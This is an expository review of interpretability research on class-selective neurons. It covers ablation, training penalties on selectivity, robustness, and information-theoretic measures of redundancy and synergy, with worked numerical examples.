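The activation function also influences what neurons learn, which may affect whether ranking them can work. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes of two clusters each. They froze the output weights at 1 or −1 and trained only the weights into the hidden neurons, though they report that the main effects don't depend on this.

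The tanh neurons all came to respond to the difference between the two classes. Some ReLU neurons also responded to the class, while others came to respond more strongly to one cluster within a class.

The reason lies in how a neuron's incoming weights $w$ change during training. Apart from the learning rate, the update is

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \varepsilon_i \, \sigma'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $\varepsilon_i$ is the network's error on that input times the neuron's output weight, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU is zero for any input that leaves the neuron off. A ReLU neuron therefore learns only from inputs that already switch it on, and it strengthens whatever preference its random starting weights gave it. The slope of tanh is greatest for sums near zero, so a tanh neuron learns most from the inputs to which it responds weakly.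 Differences in its response to clusters of the same class then tend to even out.

In an idealized version of this task with equally frequent clusters, a neuron that is on for both clusters of one class has a class information of 1 bit, while a neuron that is on for just one cluster has 0.31 bits. An indicator can therefore rank the neurons in a ReLU layer that contains both kinds. In a tanh layer, every neuron would score close to 1 bit and could replace any other, so the order of removal would hardly matter.

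If sigmoid neurons behave like tanh neurons, this could explain the weak link. The resemblance is plausible because the sigmoid also flattens at both ends, but Alleman and colleagues compared only tanh and ReLU and did no ablation. They also found that when the training data were noisy enough or the classes hard enough to separate, tanh networks kept more of the inputs' structure, much as ReLU networks did. The explanation is therefore more convincing for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. A simple test would be to compare how widely the scores vary within the sigmoid and ReLU layers of the same networks.

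### Label information under ReLU and tanh

One published comparison seems to show directly that ReLU neurons carry more information about the class than tanh or sigmoid neurons. Lan and Barner (2020), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability*, made 256 noisy greyscale images by reorienting a single picture in four ways. Two orientations belonged to one class and two to the other, so the label had an entropy of 1 bit. The networks had hidden layers of eight and six neurons. The first hidden layer carried 1.00 bits of information about the label with ReLU, 0.35 with tanh and 0.16 with the sigmoid.

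These figures come from an unusual probabilistic model. Instead of counting how often each neuron is on, Lan and Barner treat the layer as choosing one of its neurons at random for each image. The probability of choosing neuron $n$ is a softmax over the layer's activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$:

$$P(n \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_n(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{a_k(x)}}.$$

Averaging these probabilities over the images of each class gives the distribution of the chosen neuron for that class, and these distributions are used to calculate the mutual information. The mutual information measures how much one learns about the class from the identity of one randomly chosen neuron.

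This model penalizes bounded activation functions. The ReLU activations in this experiment exceeded 200. Even if two neurons have activations as close as 216 and 206, the softmax puts practically all the probability on the first. Tanh activations differ by at most 2, so no neuron can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as another.

Suppose four of eight tanh neurons output 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the other four do the reverse. Each neuron identifies the class perfectly, so on/off counting gives it a class information of 1 bit. The softmax model chooses each neuron at 1 with probability 0.22 and each neuron at −1 with probability 0.03. Knowing which neuron was chosen then provides only 0.47 bits about the class. For sigmoid neurons that output 1 and 0 in the same pattern, the figure is 0.16 bits, which matches the value Lan and Barner report. In the four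 example images they list, the sign of every neuron's sum separates the two classes.

The tanh network's output supports the same conclusion. By their measure, its output layer reached the full 1 bit about the label, but took about 200 passes through the training data, compared with 20 for the ReLU network. Once training is over, the output depends on the image only through the first layer's activations, so together those activations must also contain the full bit. The comparison may reflect how quickly the networks learn, but it does not show that tanh neurons are less informative by the class information score, or that ranking them would fail.

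### Batch normalization

The link also weakened when Amjad and colleagues combined batch normalization with dropout, and they found the results inconclusive for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. These networks classified about as well as the others and withstood random ablation better, but using the scores to choose which neurons to remove made little difference. Dropout alone had left the link intact in ReLU networks, so batch normalization is the likelier cause, though the effect may require both.

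All three scores were higher with batch normalization than with other regularizers, especially in ReLU networks. Morcos and colleagues also found higher mutual information with batch normalization when they compared four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with it and four without. But the selectivity index was substantially lower in the networks with batch normalization. They conclude that batch normalization discourages feature maps that concentrate on one class and encourages those with information about several.

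A neuron that splits the classes evenly carries more information about the class, on average, than a detector for one class, so the index can fall while information rises. Batch normalization could cause such a change just by moving a neuron's threshold. Take a ReLU neuron whose sum is 1 for class 3, −1 for four other classes and −3 for the remaining five. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of −1.8 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.33. The table assumes that the learned scale and shift have no effect, as is usual at the start of training.

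| | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for class 3 | 1 | 2.11 |
| Sum for each of four other classes | −1 | 0.60 |
| Sum for each of the remaining five | −3 | −0.90 |
| Classes that switch the neuron on | 1 | 5 |
| Class information (bits) | 0.469 | 1 |
| KL selectivity (bits) | 3.32 | 1 |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.77 |

The neuron's incoming weights are the same in both columns. Only the position and scale of its sums have changed, but it now responds to five classes instead of one.

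A neuron that is always on changes differently. If its sum is 5 for class 3 and 1 for every other class, subtracting the mean of 1.4 leaves it on for class 3 only. Its class information rises from 0 to 0.469 bits, its KL selectivity from 0 to 3.32 bits and its selectivity index from 0.67 to 1. Class information rises in both examples, but selectivity falls in the earlier one and rises in this one. This might be why the two groups agree about information, even though KL selectivity rose in one study and the selectivity index fell in the other. This is only a hypothesis, because training also changes the weights, and the network can learn a shift that undoes the recentering.

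Reviving dead neurons could explain part of the rise in information, since dead neurons have a score of zero, but it can't explain the drop in the selectivity index. Dead feature maps also have an index of 0, so they lowered the average in the networks without batch normalization. The remaining maps in those networks must have been selective enough to outweigh them.

Amjad and colleagues suggest that the scores stopped predicting importance because batch normalization combined with dropout makes the deeper layers more redundant, so each neuron is informative but others can replace it. The robustness to random ablation fits this explanation, and Morcos and colleagues saw the same robustness in their convolutional networks. Batch normalization may also leave fewer dead neurons, which are the easiest to rank. Both explanations could be true, and repeating the comparison on live neurons would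 be enough to test the second. Neither explains why Ranadive and colleagues found that selective neurons matter less than average in most of ResNet-50, which has both ReLU and batch normalization.

### Untested activation functions

No published study appears to have repeated the within-layer ablation test with tanh, GELU or SwiGLU. The work on tanh described here did not remove neurons, and the 2026 ablation experiments on audio and language models used other scores. It is therefore unknown whether the indicators predict importance in networks with current activation functions.

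GELU would be an informative test because it is close to ReLU. A GELU neuron whose sum is always below −4 outputs almost exactly zero, so it is effectively dead and zeroing it is harmless. If dead neurons produced most of the ReLU result, GELU networks with many such neurons should show a similar link. Binning needs more care with GELU because sums of −2 and −0.1 give nearly the same output, about −0.046, so two classes can produce different sums in a neuron but nearly the same output.

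With SwiGLU, the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as "on". A neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it is close to zero if either one is. Its sign also depends on both, so a threshold at zero would no longer separate the images that open the gate from those that close it.

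## Training networks to be more or less class-selective

Ablation shows which neurons a trained network relies on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. When an experimenter removes a selective neuron, the remaining neurons have already adapted to its presence. If training had discouraged selectivity from the start, the network might have found a different solution that worked equally well.

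Leavitt and Morcos trained convolutional networks with a penalty or reward for class selectivity. Their experiment bears on the claim that average scores correlate with accuracy across networks. It is better evidence than a comparison of networks that happen to differ in selectivity, because the experimenters controlled the difference.

### Adding the selectivity index to the loss

The selectivity index changes smoothly with the weights, so it can be part of the loss:

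$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}.$$

$SI_{u,l}$ is the selectivity index of neuron $u$ in layer $l$, $U_l$ is the number of neurons in that layer, and $L$ is the number of convolutional layers. Because training minimizes the loss, a negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training. The formula leaves out the output layer, which must be class-selective for the network to classify.

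Averaging within each layer first keeps the wide late layers from dominating the overall average. If one layer has 64 neurons with a mean index of 0.1 and another has 512 with a mean index of 0.5, the average of the two layer means is 0.30, but the average over all 576 neurons is 0.46.

At $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, the same amount as raising the probability of the true class by about 14 percent on every image. The penalty is therefore large enough to influence training, but if lowering the index also reduced accuracy by much, the loss would usually rise.

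During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index for each batch. For Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a batch of 4,096 images has only about 20 per class, so the per-batch values are noisy. The values they report come from the whole test set.

### Accuracy with less and more selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity.

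| Network | Mean index without penalty | Mean index with penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent with a selectivity penalty of $\alpha = -1$, and every penalty from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant gain. Once the mean selectivity index fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped by increasing amounts. The penalty didn't improve accuracy in the other two networks, but ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy.

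Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18 and VGG16, the drop was significant even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest reward tested. At $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25 percent.

Rewarding selectivity caused many ReLU neurons in ResNet20 to die, and the resulting loss of capacity could have lowered accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which keeps neurons from dying by having a small slope for negative sums. No dead neurons remained, but accuracy still collapsed.

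A neuron can also have a high index because it fires for only a few images. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, most neurons in ResNet20 still responded to over 80 percent of the images.

In a summary for general readers, Meta AI (2020), the successor to the laboratory where Leavitt and Morcos worked, considers whether selectivity helps a network function or is only a by-product, and suggests that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without harming performance. That fits ResNet20 and roughly fits VGG16, but ResNet18 naturally learned more selectivity than was best for its accuracy.

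### Did selectivity move to combinations of neurons?

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity. If two neurons each respond to a mixture of cats and dogs, neither has a high index, but a weighted sum of their activations may respond only to cats. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, a method for comparing two layers that ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the layer's activations, a penalized network would be about as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalized one. Instead, penalized networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other at every penalty except the weakest one in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activations, but this comparison doesn't show that the difference was in selectivity.

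In the second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions (weighted combinations of neurons) with the highest average selectivity index. They chose the directions using validation images and measured the index on test images. On average over the layers, even these directions became less selective as the penalty grew.

In the last two convolutional layers, though, the best directions were about equally selective whatever the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer has to compute each class's score from a weighted sum of its inputs. Near the output, the penalty may mostly spread class selectivity over several neurons.

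Adding a constant to a neuron's activations also lowers the index, without mixing neurons. A neuron with a mean activation of 1 for its strongest class and 0.2 for the others has an index of 0.67. Adding 1 to all of its activations lowers the index to 0.25, and the biases of the next layer can cancel the addition. The direction search would detect this shift, because Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each direction's minimum before computing the index. The shift therefore can't explain the drop in earlier layers, but it could partly explain what happens in the last two.

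Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers raised accuracy in ResNet18 and had little or no effect in ResNet20. Penalizing it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Selectivity thus seems less useful in early layers than in late ones, which agrees with the ablation results for ResNet-50. But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers still lowered accuracy in both networks.

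### Selective neurons in the first epochs of training

To find out why networks learn selectivity if they can do without much of it, Ranadive and colleagues measured it in ResNet-50 after each epoch (one pass through the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks of layers during the first epoch. In the first three blocks, it then fell over the next few epochs before levelling off, while in the last block it stayed high.

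They also ablated the most selective neurons at different points in training. In the first and third blocks, this reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The trend was less clear in the second block. In all three blocks, ablating random neurons reduced accuracy more at every epoch, so the most selective neurons were not more important than others, even early in training.

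To test whether the early rise matters for learning, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty, $\alpha = -20$, to the first three blocks. Networks penalized from the beginning became much less accurate. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was nearly the same as without it. This effect of timing may explain why strong penalties did so much harm in Leavitt and Morcos's networks, where the penalty applied from the start.

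In one experiment by Ranadive and colleagues, suppressing selectivity at the start of training delayed learning but did not prevent it. When they removed the penalty after the first four epochs, the network had caught up by about epoch 20. It failed to recover only when the penalty stayed on. Their conclusion that the early emergence of selective neurons is essential to successful training therefore looks too strong.

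A strong penalty might also disrupt the start of training for reasons other than the missing selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, so more early selectivity is not always better. A mild penalty of $\alpha = -1$ hardly changed accuracy, whether it started at the beginning of training or after five epochs. Ranadive and colleagues did not reproduce the gain that Leavitt and Morcos found in ResNet18 at this value, but they left the last block unpenalized and ran these comparisons for only 20 epochs.

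They suggest that the early rise occurs because the network is at first close to linear, so all its layers learn similar, crude class detectors together. Consistent with this, the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first epochs than later. They did not test the explanation by changing how linear the network was.

### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

The accuracies discussed so far were measured on clean test images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used altered images to test networks trained for lower or higher selectivity. They found that the best level of selectivity depends on the kind of alteration.

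One test used Tiny ImageNetC, which contains Tiny ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ResNet18's accuracy, averaged over all kinds and levels, rose from 13.5 percent without a penalty to 17 percent at $\alpha = -2$. ResNet18 improved on all 15 kinds of corruption, ResNet50 improved on 14 of them, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of the 19 kinds applied to CIFAR-10. The benefit remained when Leavitt and Morcos controlled for differences in accuracy on clean images.

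The other test used adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's loss. The less selective networks were more vulnerable to all but very weak attacks, where they had a small advantage because they were more accurate to begin with.

Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on how the networks respond to small changes in the input. In less selective networks, these changes affected the output more, and the sensitivity of individual neurons varied less from image to image. An attack can then rely on many neurons responding together. Random corruption isn't aimed at the directions that matter most for the classification, so the same sensitivity may do less harm.

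Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training networks to be more robust changes their selectivity. Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image to make networks more robust to corruption, lowered average selectivity. Training on attacked images raised it, and stronger attacks raised it more. They conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other. The experiments show that these training methods change selectivity, but not that robustness itself causes the change, because the methods also change much else in a network.

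Even the sign of the relationship between a network's class selectivity and its accuracy therefore depends on the test images. The same drop in the selectivity index can accompany higher accuracy on blurred photographs and lower accuracy under adversarial attack.

### Selectivity in larger models

Comparing models of different sizes is one way to look for a link between selectivity and accuracy, since larger models are usually more accurate. Dravid and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026 for language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They divided each model's neurons into two groups, shared neurons and the rest. A neuron is shared if it and a neuron in an independently trained model each correlate more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model.

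As the models grew, the shared neurons became more selective, while the rest stayed unselective or became less selective. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60 percent. The average selectivity over all neurons, which the network claim concerns, therefore need not rise.

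Their measures of selectivity also differ from the selectivity index. For language models, they compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary and checked whether a few tokens stood out. For vision models, they used another AI model to judge whether the images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. For both, they also measured the excess kurtosis of each neuron's weighted sums, which is high when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

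Kurtosis doesn't depend on class labels. A signal that is on for a tenth of the images has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, whether those images all belong to one class or are chosen at random. A signal that perfectly separates five classes from five others has an excess kurtosis of −2, although it carries more information about class. So a trend in kurtosis can't be read as a trend in class selectivity.

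Ablating the 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia-160M, only about 7 percent of the model's neurons, did far more damage than ablating random ones. But Dravid and colleagues chose these neurons because they had counterparts in GPT-2, not because they were selective. A test of selectivity would have to compare more and less selective neurons within the shared group.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed nearly the opposite, that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons respond to only one feature. They switched off a neuron that responded to French text in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the loss on French rose less in the larger models. This could mean that specialized neurons become less useful as models grow, or that larger models have more neurons that can replace the missing one.

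The two findings are compatible, since a shrinking share of the neurons can become more selective while the model depends less on any one of them. But comparing models of different sizes can't show whether selectivity helps.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks, including the language model BERT, with a method that suppresses single-feature neurons. They report that the method performed well on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. But they detected these neurons without class labels, by measuring how far an activation lies from the neuron's mean relative to its usual spread. Like kurtosis, this measure picks out rare, extreme activations, so the result doesn't show how lower class selectivity would affect accuracy.

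### Average selectivity as a predictor of accuracy

The training experiments are the best evidence on whether a network's mean selectivity index indicates its accuracy, and they count against a simple relationship. ResNet18 was about equally accurate at mean indices of 0.35 and 0.12, and most accurate in between. Raising selectivity well above its usual level reliably lowered accuracy, but reducing it raised accuracy in one network and had little effect in others until the reduction was extreme. A lower mean index therefore doesn't reliably indicate a more accurate network.

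These results are consistent with the finding that removing selective neurons can harm some trained networks. A network that learned selective neurons may depend on them, even if it could have learned to classify equally well without them.

The results also concern only the selectivity index in convolutional image classifiers. They don't show that class information is unnecessary or harmful. A penalty on the index could leave average class information unchanged or raise it, just as batch normalization lowered the index but raised mutual information in Morcos and colleagues' networks.

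*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that comes closer to mutual information. In some epochs, gates let each feature map in the last convolutional layer pass on its output only for the class or classes assigned to it. The network learned these assignments during training and ran without the gates afterwards.

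The class-selectivity score is each feature map's highest mutual information with a yes/no label for any one class, averaged over the maps. On CIFAR-10, gated training raised this score from 0.112 to 0.160 and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 91.9 percent compared with 91.7 for ordinary training. On ImageNet, gated training lowered accuracy from 69.8 to 67.8 percent.

This score still favours neurons that single out one class. With ten equally frequent classes, a perfect detector for one class scores 0.33 nats. A neuron that separates five classes from the other five scores 0.07, though it carries about twice as much class information. A direct test would reward or penalize average class information itself during training. On/off counts don't change smoothly with the weights, so this would require a smooth estimate of mutual information that training can raise or lower.

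## Neurons that duplicate or complete one another

Adding up the scores of single neurons doesn't measure what a layer contributes. If ten neurons each carry 0.5 bits of information about ten equally frequent classes, their scores sum to 5 bits, although the class label has only 3.32 bits of entropy. Together, the neurons can carry less information than the sum because several of them carry the same information (redundancy), or more because some class information is available only from several neurons together (synergy).

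Amjad and colleagues describe three cases in which these effects mislead a ranking. Their cases are abstract, so the numbers here are invented.

### Three cases in which single scores mislead

In one case, every neuron in a layer is most selective for the same easy class. Suppose there are ten equally frequent classes and 18 on/off neurons. Nine of the neurons are pure detectors, which are on only for class 0. The other nine are mixed. Each is on for all of class 0 and for 90 percent of the images in one other class, which is different for each neuron. KL selectivity is 3.32 bits for a pure detector and 2.40 bits for a mixed neuron, and class 0 gives the maximum over classes for all 18.

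A ranking by KL selectivity puts the nine pure detectors at the top, but they only indicate whether an image belongs to class 0. A classifier using only these detectors could reach at most 20 percent accuracy, by getting class 0 right and guessing among the other nine classes. The mixed neurons alone allow 92 percent. Removing the nine lowest scorers would therefore ruin the classifier, while removing the nine highest might do no harm. Class information ranks the neurons better here, giving 0.65 bits for a mixed neuron and 0.47 for a pure detector.

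Two neurons can also have identical outputs. If both are on for the same five of ten classes, each has 1 bit of class information and ranks high, but together they still have only 1 bit. Ablation doesn't necessarily reveal this redundancy. Suppose each has a weight of 1 to the same neuron in the next layer. Setting one of them to zero halves their joint contribution to that neuron's sum, and accuracy may fall even though the layer still carries the same information. Doubling the remaining neuron's weight would restore the network's original output.

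The last case is the exclusive-or, with two classes and two neurons whose four combinations of on and off are equally common. An image belongs to class 1 if exactly one neuron is on, and to class 0 otherwise. Each neuron is on for half the images in each class, so its class information, KL selectivity and selectivity index are all zero, even though the two neurons together determine the class.

A ranking by any of these three scores puts the exclusive-or pair at the bottom, next to the dead neurons. If the network relies on the pair, ablating either neuron lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, and ablating the other then lowers it no further. With duplicates, accuracy tends to fall only after the second ablation. Of the four scores, only neuron entropy would rank the pair high, because each neuron has the maximum of 1 bit.

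| Neurons | Sum of their class information (bits) | Class information when read together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine detectors of the same class | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Two identical neurons | 2 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 1 |

### What the shape of an ablation curve suggests

An ablation curve hints at redundancy when fewer top-ranked neurons are enough for full accuracy than one has to remove to make the network fail. The fourth layer of a CIFAR-10 network showed such a gap, and Amjad and colleagues found others in their narrowing network:

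| Hidden layers | Regularizer | Layer | Top neurons that suffice | Top neurons to remove before the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 500, 250, 500 | L2 | 4 | 100 | 250 |
| 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | L2 | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | Dropout | 3 | 50 | 150 |

They judge the last layer of the 250-500-250-500 network more redundant than that of the narrowing network. It has more spare neurons, but the ratio of the two numbers is nearly the same in both networks, at 2.5 and 2.3.

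Synergy is harder to recognize. They suspected it in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with L2 regularization, partly because accuracy fell in an almost straight line when they removed neurons in order of score. In the second layer of the narrowing network, removing the neurons ranked from about 500 to 600 even improved accuracy. Synergy might explain this too, if removing the top 400 had left conflicting signals that further removal cleared up, but they concede that this seems far-fetched.

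Either redundancy or synergy can also make the ranked order do about as well as a random one. In the preprint, Amjad and colleagues use the scores to tell them apart. Neurons in the second MNIST layer had high class information, which suggests redundancy. Those in the first CIFAR-10 layer had high entropy but little class information, which suggests synergy. However, neurons that mostly respond to something irrelevant could also have high entropy and little class information, so Amjad and colleagues are right to call these readings hypotheses.

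There is a separate argument for redundancy in deep layers. The class information of single neurons tends to rise with depth, but the information in the whole layer can't, because each layer computes its outputs only from the layer before. If two layers are equally wide, the later one then has a higher sum of individual scores but no more total information, so it must have more overlap relative to synergy. However, the limit on total information applies to a layer's exact outputs, whereas the scores come from on/off counts.

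### Splitting class information into parts

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, is an attempt to measure redundancy and synergy directly. For two neurons with outputs $T_1$ and $T_2$, it splits their joint class information into four parts. The redundant part $R$ is available from either neuron. The unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each available from only one of them, and the synergistic part $S$ requires both. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

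$$I(T_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(T_2;Y) = R + U_2, \qquad I(T_1,T_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

If no part can be negative, the equations give the expected answers for the simplest cases. Two identical neurons with 1 bit each have $R = 1$ and nothing else, and the exclusive-or pair has only $S = 1$. But three equations can't generally determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves

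$$I(T_1,T_2;Y) - I(T_1;Y) - I(T_2;Y) = S - R,$$

so ordinary mutual information fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Suppose there are four equally frequent classes, with neuron 1 on for classes 1 and 2 and neuron 2 on for classes 1 and 3. Each neuron has 1 bit of class information, and together they have 2 bits and identify the class. Synergy and redundancy must then be equal, but both could be 0, both could be 1 bit, or both could be anything in between.

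A further definition has to settle the matter, and classical information theory doesn't supply one, as *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) points out. Researchers have proposed many. Three of them give three different answers for these two neurons:

| Definition of redundancy | Redundancy in the example (bits) | Can parts be negative? | Works for more than two neurons? |
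|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's original | 1 | No | Yes |
| BROJA | 0 | No | No |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | Yes | Yes |

Williams and Beer measure redundancy by taking, for each class, the smaller amount of information that either neuron provides about it. Both neurons provide 1 bit about every class, so the redundancy is 1 bit, even though they divide the classes differently. Critics object that this treats equal amounts of information as the same information. A simpler rule, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes as a common choice, takes the smaller of the two neurons' mutual information with the class and also gives 1 bit.

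The shared-exclusions definition measures what one would learn from being told that at least one of the two neurons' readings is correct. In the example, being told this rules out one of the four classes and raises the probability of the true class from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits.

The disagreement is unlikely to end with a definition that has every desirable property. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no definition can keep three familiar features of mutual information at once: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and a target with two components obeys a chain rule. Under the chain rule, the redundancy about both components equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

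The two neurons from the example are enough for the proof. One can describe each class by whether neuron 1 is on and whether the two neurons differ.

- Start with whether neuron 1 is on. Neuron 2 carries no information about this, so the redundancy is zero. Once it is known, neuron 1 has nothing to add about whether the neurons differ, so the redundancy is again zero. The total is 0 bits.
- Start with whether the neurons differ. Neither neuron alone carries any information about this, so the redundancy is zero. Once it is known, either neuron reveals whether neuron 1 is on, so both carry the same 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

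The redundancy would therefore depend on the order in which one lists the two facts, even though relabelling them should not change it. So a measured amount of redundancy in a network means little without the definition used.

### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the shared-exclusions definition to measure how many neurons one has to read at once to obtain a typical piece of class information. With more than two neurons, the parts include mixtures, such as information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. Let $\Pi_\alpha$ be the size of part $\alpha$, and $m_\alpha$ the smallest number of neurons that provides it. In the mixture just described, $m_\alpha = 1$. The representational complexity of a layer with outputs $T$ is the weighted average

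$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;Y)} \sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

$C$ is 1 when each of four classes has its own neuron, and 1.67 when four on/off neurons encode 16 classes as binary numbers. For an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight output levels each, $C$ is 1.89, slightly below the 2 one might expect, because of the shared-exclusions definition.

The number of parts limits the method to tiny layers. Five neurons have 7,579 parts, and six have more than 7.8 million. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore trained MNIST networks that narrowed to three successive layers of five tanh neurons, with only eight possible output values per neuron. The networks still classified 95.1 percent of the test images correctly. Representational complexity fell towards 1 during training and from each of these layers to the next. Two five-neuron layers at the end of a convolutional CIFAR-10 network showed the same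 trends.

In deeper layers, more of the class information was available from single neurons. This fits the rise in individual scores that Amjad and colleagues observed, but it doesn't establish redundancy, because $C$ is 1 both when each piece of information is in just one neuron and when every neuron has a copy. The trend also depends on the measure, since an alternative that Ehrlich and colleagues computed did not fall from layer to layer.

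Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate the two situations with quantities that don't require choosing a definition of redundancy:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_j I(T_j;Y)}{I(T;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_j I(T_j;Y \mid T_{-j})}{I(T;Y)}.$$

$T_{-j}$ stands for all the neurons in the layer except neuron $j$. The degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the average number of single neurons that provide a piece of class information. The degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the average number of neurons whose individual removal would lose that information. Two identical neurons have $\bar r = 2$ and $\bar v = 0$, while the exclusive-or pair has $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 2$. If each neuron has its own separate information, both are 1. A layer that combines duplicates with an exclusive-or pair can also give 1 for both, so these values don't show that each neuron has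 separate information.

In MNIST networks much like those of Ehrlich and colleagues, the two deeper five-neuron layers had higher redundancy than the first one in all ten runs, and their vulnerability was lower. This supports the inference that deep layers are redundant, since $\bar r$ compares the sum of the individual scores with the information in the whole layer, the same two quantities used in that argument.

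Gutknecht and colleagues also ablated neurons one at a time by setting them to zero. A neuron's own contribution to $\bar v$ predicted how much accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers and between 0.47 and 0.83 within each. Weight sizes, activation statistics and a gradient-based estimate mostly failed to predict the drop. Vulnerability avoids the problem with duplicates because it includes only what the rest of the layer can't supply. Ablating a redundant neuron may still reduce accuracy, though, since the next layer's fixed weights may not use the remaining copy.

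Training with dropout, which silenced one random neuron of a layer at each step, reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Removing a neuron then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in networks trained without dropout.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) tested synergy more directly, on simpler tasks. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, they trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons either to copy one of two inputs or to compute their exclusive-or. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with every other neuron in its layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially on the exclusive-or task. Dropout increased redundancy on both tasks, but the exclusive-or networks remained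 sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues caution that a neuron can have high synergy with each of its neighbours even if the rest of the layer preserves all of its information.

### Redundancy in the first layer or the last?

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They used the O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, developed to measure the balance of redundancy and synergy in a group of variables. For a group $Z$ of $n$ variables, it is

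$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j}) \right],$$

where $Z_{-j}$ is the group without variable $j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For two neurons and the class, the O-information equals $R - S$. It is 1 bit if both neurons copy a two-way class label and −1 bit for the exclusive-or.

Clauw and colleagues trained 20 MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and no regularizer. In each layer, they searched for the groups of neurons that, together with the class label, had the highest and lowest O-information. They tried every group of six, then enlarged the best group one neuron at a time. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. They say this seems to contradict the findings of Amjad and colleagues.

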